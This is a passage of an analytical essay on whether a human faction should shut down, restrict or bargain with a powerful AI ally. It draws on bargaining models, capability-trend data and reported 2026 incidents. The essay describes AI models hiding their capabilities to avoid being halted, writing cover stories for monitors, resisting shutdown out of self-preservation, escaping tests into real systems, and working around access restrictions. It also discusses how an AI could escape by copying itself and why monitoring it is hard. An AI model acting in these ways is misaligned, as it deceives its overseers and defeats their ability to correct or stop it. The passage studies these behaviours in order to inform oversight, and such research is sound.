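Each year of waiting gives the faction another year of the AI's help, at the risk that the AI becomes too strong to stop. Let *s* be the chance of that happening within a year. In the second situation in the table, waiting a year and then deciding again is worth up to

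1 + 0.9 × [2*s* + 4.25 × (1 − *s*)] = 4.825 − 2.025*s*

Waiting is better than striking now if *s* is below about 28 per cent, or below 15 per cent if the AI would leave the faction with nothing once the AI was stronger. If the faction could do just as well without the AI, it should wait only if *s* is below 2 per cent. A faction with a valuable AI ally should therefore accept a much larger risk before striking, even if it distrusts the AI.

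The faction could also restrict the AI without destroying it. It could stop training stronger versions, cut the AI's access to weapons and networks, or go back to an older model for sensitive work. Britain had no similar option in 1945 because it could not limit the size of the Red Army. Suppose restrictions leave the faction with 70 per cent of the prize each year but carry a 5 per cent yearly risk that the AI escapes and takes everything. Restricting the AI is then worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 4.8, compared with 4.25 for a shutdown. A shutdown is better if the yearly risk is above about 7 per cent.

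This assumes that the AI tolerates restrictions. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as attacks on the AI because any of them could keep it from its goal. Totschnig (2023) warns in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. If the faction's first restrictions convinced the AI that a shutdown was coming, they could provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent.

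### When the AI no longer needs people

Most work on this subject compares peace with war, but Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares peace with life before AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, so people living beside a strong AI might make a deal and still have far less than they had before AI existed.

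The model divides one unit of resources between humans and the AI. The outcome depends on six main variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability | How much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| Independence (*θ*) | The fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help |
| Alignment | The weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal |
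| Bargaining power | Advantages such as patience or speed, which affect who gains more from a deal |
| Cost of conflict for humans | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if there is no deal |
| Cost of conflict for the AI (*γ*) | The output the AI loses if there is no deal, as a fraction of its maximum |

An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in return for what they supply or to avoid the harm they can do. Let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI. They can get it from such an AI only if

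*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

In Mohseni's main example, people need a third of the resources. If they cannot hurt the AI, trade can protect them only until the AI can do two-thirds of its work without them. This condition does not depend directly on how intelligent the AI is, so people could be better off with a brilliant AI that still needed human-run chip factories than with a less intelligent one that needed nobody.

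The formula also shows how much the off switch protects the faction. While the faction can stop the AI completely, *γ* is as large as *θ*, the right side equals 1, and the AI would accept almost any terms. As the faction loses that power, *γ* falls towards zero, and the faction's protection comes to depend on the AI's need for people.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one for humans. According to the result on bargaining power, a strong enough negotiator will give people only enough to keep them working, or enough to make them prefer a deal to no deal, whichever is more. If people would lose half their welfare without a deal, an AI with all the bargaining power could leave them with only the other half, even while it depended on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. With an AI that cared nothing for people, a deal that left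 both sides better off was possible in 62 per cent of the combinations, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

Once the AI no longer needs anyone's help and has no one to fear, only alignment can keep people as well off as before. How much alignment that takes depends on how much use the AI has for extra resources. If more capable AIs always have more use for them, the alignment required approaches perfection.

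### Why a fairly good ally may be the one to stop

Mohseni's proposition on commitment describes a choice close to the faction's. In a two-period model, humans can halt the AI's development after the first period and keep their existing deal, or let it continue and make a new deal with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the new deal to be worse for them. Halting can leave both sides poorer, because a stronger AI might produce enough to give everyone more. If the AI could commit to a fair split, humans would never halt when both sides could gain by continuing. But it can't, for the same reason that a rising state can't credibly promise restraint.

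In a worked example, the AI's capability rises fifty-fold between the periods. Mohseni varied its later independence and bargaining power and counted how often humans would make a halt that hurt both sides:

| Alignment (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

Moderate alignment makes halting more common because people have more to lose when the AI already gives them everything in the first period, as it does at an alignment of 0.8. A faction could therefore have a stronger motive to stop an AI that had served it well than one that had served it poorly.

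But halting carries no penalty for humans in this model, because the halt always works, the AI does not retaliate, and the first deal continues forever. This amounts to restricting the AI perfectly, whereas shutting it down would end its help. A real faction would have reason to halt less often than these percentages suggest.

The proposition on information is more troubling for a faction that plans to wait and watch. If the faction will halt the AI on discovering that it has become highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by appearing weaker, as long as it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of going undetected. For example, if continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch half of all attempts, the AI gains by hiding whenever it loses less than 5 by doing so. An aligned AI also wants to continue, so it hides for the same reason as a misaligned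 one. Tests then fail to show which AIs have become dangerous, and catching an AI hiding its capability does not prove that it is misaligned.

This proposition holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since otherwise people would not trust a weak test result. Still, it shows that the obvious plan of using the AI until it gets too strong and then switching it off gives the AI a reason to hide how capable it is. Mohseni recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

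One serious objection to the argument as a whole is that an AI with modest aims might be easy to satisfy, and so would need far less than perfect alignment. Mohseni accepts this. Another is that an AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone, with what they had before. Mohseni replies that an AI could impoverish people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. This is plausible for an AI with unlimited aims, but the model assumes such aims and does not show that AIs will have them. It also does not show that the end of mutual benefit leads to war.

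### Why the two sides might misjudge each other

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AIs with roughly human-level power. He expects three problems to be worse between humans and these AIs than between states.

Each side may misjudge its chances. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how it would do in a conflict, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People who think of AI as an obedient tool may also assume they are certain to win. A faction that has just defeated its human rivals seems especially likely to make that mistake.

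The AI may also gain strength in sudden jumps, through a new training method or by improving its own design. That could leave no time for the small concessions that can settle a gradual shift in power peacefully. Worse, the main things to bargain over are themselves sources of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, and permission for even limited self-improvement would strengthen it. Russell's ultimatum had the same flaw, since accepting it would have weakened the Soviet Union.

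Finally, a limited conflict might not stay limited. In the Korean War, China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea. Armies have also held back from using gas or nuclear weapons because each side could recognise the limit and expect the other to respect it. An AI may have no cities, civilians or prisoners of its own to protect by sparing human ones, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein fears that both sides could want a limited war and still end up in a total one.

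This last argument is weaker for the faction than for humanity in general, because the faction and the AI would already have worked together and could count at least one thing, computing power. A limit on how many chips the AI may use is about as clear as a river or a border. The faction would still have to find out whether the AI was secretly using others.

Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, caps on their growth, trade, and even a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests using AIs with very different designs, so that they find it hard to act together. This would also let the faction shut down one AI without losing all its AI help. Caps should be easier to keep once the faction has no strong rival racing against it. Giving AIs territory or a place in democratic government looks riskier, because an AI that can copy itself could soon outnumber human voters,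 and its own territory would protect it from a shutdown.

### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein describe the present relationship between humans and a misaligned AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In their example, each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

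A simple promise not to switch off the AI would not solve this. Humans would give up more by keeping the promise as the AI became more valuable, so the AI would expect them to break it. Salib and Goldstein add that if AIs are growing stronger, humans have even more reason to strike early. The promise also works only with certain numbers. To make the AI obey, humans must leave it more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000, which is possible with 5,000 to share but not with 3,999.

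Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. An AI might sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts can enforce small deals, and the gains from many of them add up. An AI with property also has something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it.

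A rough calculation shows how trade could discourage an attack. A side that attacks a peaceful partner gains 2,000 over leaving it alone. If trade is worth an extra 250 a year to each side, and each values next year at 0.9 of this year, the trade is worth 250 / (1 − 0.9) = 2,500 in total. That is more than the gain from attacking, so each side does better by leaving a peaceful partner alone. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. In this simple version, trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, where war could still start because one side suspects the other of planning to attack.

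Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein expect that to take a long time, because even an AI that was better at every job might leave some jobs to people so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones. Mohseni answers that this work would also have to be worth more to the AI than the resources people need to live as well as before. Mohseni has the better argument here, and Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside AIs so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans".

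Salib and Goldstein assume that the law constrains human owners, which is reasonable for a company in a country with independent courts. But a faction that has beaten all its rivals may control the courts, in which case the AI would have to trust its most likely attacker to enforce its contracts. Giving the AI rights might also speed up the shift in power by letting it earn money and buy computing power, though Salib and Goldstein argue that this danger is smaller than it looks.

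### Can a stronger side promise not to strike?

The faction, which is stronger now, would have to convince the AI that it won't be shut down, and the AI would have to convince the faction that it won't take over later. The closest study of such promises is about states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a rival might otherwise start a preventive war.

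They find that the usual ways of showing good faith work badly. A country could spend a large sum to prove it means no harm, but an aggressive country would spend the same sum, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong. A penalty for breaking a promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, which here could be control of almost everything. Even a sincere promise may not last, since governments change and power may change the people who hold it. Likewise, the faction could get new leaders, and later training could change the AI's aims.

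Patell and Guest also consider stronger devices that don't yet exist. A country could keep many of its chips abroad, where the host could seize or destroy them if the country attacked. An automatic system could cut the power to the country's military data centres after it launched a first strike. The faction could build something similar to restrain its AI, but the AI might learn to disable the device or help build a successor that the device didn't control. The chips would also need an independent host, and the faction may have already defeated everyone who could have hosted them.

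A promise between the faction and its AI would differ from one between states because the faction can try to train its AI to refuse to seize power, while no government can redesign another's intentions. Patell and Guest discuss similar guarantees for American AI systems, and warn that developers can't yet make AIs refuse reliably and that outsiders would struggle to check whether they do. The AI has no comparable way to change the faction's leaders, so its trust in them would have to be based on something else.

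They also find, more hopefully, that a promise need not be perfect. If rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain overwhelming power or misuse it, modest reassurance may keep them from war, and it may need to last only until the balance changes. The faction could likewise aim for a peace that lasts until it understands the AI's aims or has built a replacement it trusts.

### Strike, wait or bargain

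The case for striking early is strongest when the faction can do without the AI and the faction's rivals cannot recover. An unnecessary shutdown would deprive the faction of years of the AI's work, but it could build another AI later. If it waits too long, it may never get another chance to act. After 1949 the United States could still deter a Soviet attack with its own bombs, but a faction whose AI had overtaken it might have no comparable deterrent.

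A faction that waits keeps the AI's help, gets time to find out whether its suspicions are right, and avoids turning an ally into an enemy through a failed shutdown. But the time is useful only if the faction learns from it and stays able to act. If the faction keeps making the AI stronger while it waits, it gives up the main advantage of waiting, because it shortens the time in which it can still act against the AI.

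A bargain would limit the AI's growth and give it something it wants, such as computing time for its own goal or a promise to store it instead of deleting it. Mohseni argues that people should build ways to enforce such commitments while they can still halt the AI, because later the AI will have more say over the terms. A bargain is probably the best choice for a faction that can check whether the limits are holding, since it keeps most of the AI's help and slows the shift in power that makes war tempting. If the faction cannot check them, the argument for an early shutdown is much stronger.

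The faction's best choice may not be the best one for everyone else. Mohseni finds that the AI gives generous terms only for what it cannot get elsewhere, so a faction that alone controls the chips has far more leverage than the general public. In one example, a group of 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's essential supplies. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is only half independent. The gap comes from assuming that the public has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, but both seem likely after one faction has defeated all the others. Such a faction could reasonably keep its AI ally long after most people would have wanted it switched off.

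## Would the faction recognise its last chance, and could it act on it?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, long enough for its leaders to order studies, argue about them and change their minds. A faction with a powerful AI might have much less time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

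In one year, doubling at this rate multiplies the horizon by

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

At the current rate, the horizon would grow more than 12,000-fold over 49 months, from 27 hours to about 170 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a lot could change while a government decides what to do. Truman's officials took about two months to write NSC 68, and at the current rate the horizon would grow by half in that time.

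### Why task length does not measure power

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a computer can check. The people who set the times are skilled but new to the task. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours, or do everything a person does in that time. Models do worse when the work is messier.

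AI models are also weaker at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. An AI trying to outlast its owners would need some judgement about people, but it would also need to break into computers, which is one of the things models do best.

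The gap between tests and real work can be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that in September the best models could do 26.7-hour benchmark tasks with 80 per cent reliability. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Reliability also matters less for some tasks, such as an AI copying itself out of a data centre, where it needs to succeed only once even if most of its attempts fail.

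Even on the benchmark, a model with a tenfold longer time horizon is not necessarily ten times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can measure how much better one AI is than another, the way a thermometer measures how much hotter one day is than another.

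An AI's power also depends on which systems it can access. A brilliant model on an isolated computer has less power than a mediocre one that runs the electricity grid. The faction most needs to know how likely a shutdown is to still work, and METR's benchmark does not measure that.

### How precise would the warning have to be?

The faction might still choose a certain time horizon as a rough signal to act. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, models take more than four months to improve that much, so this error alone could make the faction act more than four months too early or too late.

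The faction would also have trouble forecasting. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who soon joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR put a new model at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from harder tasks and is not directly comparable. The CIA had similar trouble predicting the date of the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet test was a single event, whereas an AI could become impossible to stop without any event to mark the date.

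A small error in the estimated risk could change the decision. Under the earlier guesses for an AI that provides half of what the faction has, the faction should wait if the chance of losing control within a year is below about 28 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent a month. It should therefore keep the AI if the risk is 2 per cent a month and shut it down if the risk is 4 per cent, but nobody has a test that could tell these two risks apart.

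The risk may also rise as AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. A faction's leaders might therefore have all the data and still not know how fast their AI was improving.

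### Would anyone notice a warning sign?

In 2026 AI companies took months to find some serious incidents, even though the models involved were not trying to hide them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how its Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The earliest incident dated from April, according to PBS, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the three organisations had noticed.

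That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and it missed an incident from January. Anthropic found the incident seven months later, in August. At the current rate, the time horizon grows almost fourfold in that time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of some 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

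OpenAI was also slow to tell one of the governments affected. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had asked Claude to attack a target, removed its usual safeguards and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. None of this was a rebellion. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models seemed focused on their assigned tasks, and one stopped after identifying its target as outside the exercise. Anthropic had kept the records it needed to find what it had missed once it looked. A faction that already distrusted its AI would probably look sooner.

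But a misaligned AI would have a reason to hide the evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills, a reporter at Axios, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, but the sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check the claim. If the claim is right, companies are losing one of their main ways of catching a dangerous plan early.

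The volume of material makes this harder. In Anthropic's larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had picked out. One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years. A faction would therefore have to use AI to check AI, and it could not rely on the result if it used the model it distrusted or a closely related one.

Both companies have since built faster alarms. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. This is much faster than seven months, but half an hour can still be too long. In one of the April-to-July incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

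The faction might also blame someone other than its AI ally. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind it became one of their main needs. A faction that had recently defeated its human rivals might well suspect the survivors first.

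### Could the faction still switch the AI off?

If the AI runs only in data centres that the faction controls, the faction can cut the power. Companies can withdraw a model that does not resist. Anthropic disabled a new model in 2026 after a security directive from the White House, according to PBS. The main drawback for the faction would be losing everything that depended on the AI, which might include its banks, factories and air defences.

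Stopping an AI that had copied itself to computers around the world would be much harder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers three options with potentially global reach that the United States might use alone and at short notice if such an AI threatened a catastrophe.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a large area would take many explosions, and the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside. The pulse would be more likely to wreck the power grid, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a pre-emptive strike and retaliate.

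Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but there is no central switch. The government would need control of many companies, most of them probably abroad, and a capable AI might find other routes. People would lose financial services, traffic control and much of their emergency communications. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet.

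The last option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Nobody knows whether they would work, and they could get out of control themselves. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but notes that they would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was. The faction may therefore lose its last chance to shut the AI down without serious harm when the AI gets a working copy onto computers outside the faction's control. That could happen long before the AI was strong enough to win a conflict. A shutdown before the AI had copied itself might lose the faction some income, while a later one could do as much damage as a war.

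A distrustful faction can therefore do something more useful than forecasting. It can prolong its advantage, even while the AI improves quickly, by guarding the files that contain the AI, limiting the AI's network access and keeping other systems able to run without it. But an escape might go unnoticed for months, as the intrusions of 2026 did, so the faction could lose its easy chance to act without knowing it.

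### What have AI companies been willing to stop?

Being able to shut down an AI only helps people who are willing to do it. The decisions below were made by competing AI companies, none of which has defeated all its rivals, so they don't show a faction breaking with a victorious AI ally. They are still the best evidence so far of what people will give up when they begin to distrust a useful AI. The companies have not published what they gave up in most of these decisions, so that column is partly a judgement.

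| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | Likely cost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitments to pause on its own (February) | nothing | trust among critics | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts cybersecurity tests (July) | all its cybersecurity evaluations | delayed safety work | Anthropic |
| Anthropic cuts live internet access (October) | live access in all internal evaluations | less realistic tests | Anthropic |
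| OpenAI and Anthropic hold back their strongest models (November) | public release, so far | lost or delayed sales | each company's executives |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits on AI capability (November) | nothing yet | none yet | OpenAI, but other companies would have to agree |

Anthropic once committed to pausing under certain conditions even if its competitors did not, but it dropped that commitment in February. In November, more than a thousand people signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic can still choose to pause, but others can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

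Anthropic did stop some things quickly. On 23 July, the day it began searching its records, it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. It had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all, and it later paused some training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its response to the incidents. OpenAI also slowed some of its work, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

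The October decision followed less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it still cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026) adds that the cut-off lasts until the company has checked its security and monitoring. This was a cautious response to minor harm, but it applied to Anthropic's tests, not the products it sells.

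Decisions about the strongest models involve far more money. According to Mills, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Several fear executives will put profit first, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

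Anthropic is right about that, and the same applies to the faction. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, keeping the AI's help for itself and denying it to competitors. A faction that distrusted its AI would be tempted to do the same. But the AI would then be working where it could do the most harm, among the people and computers that build its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use AI agents throughout the day. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model, but that authority is less useful if nobody is willing to exercise it.

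The staff's position also differs from that of the British Chiefs of Staff in 1945. Churchill wanted an attack considered, and the officers who knew the size of the opposing forces talked him out of it. At the AI companies, some of the people who know the models best want to stop, and they have to persuade executives to give up something that already makes money.

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits addresses the fear that a company which stops alone will fall behind. It came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Mills reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it publicly. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman took up the idea and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, passing each limit only once they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter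 than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The limits would use a measure Pachocki had suggested, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

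A faction that had beaten its rivals could stop without anyone else's agreement. But it would lose the outside pressure that helped uncover the incidents of 2026. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it found the January case while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A faction with no competitors and no independent inspectors would have to find its own mistakes, probably with the help of the AI it was worried about.
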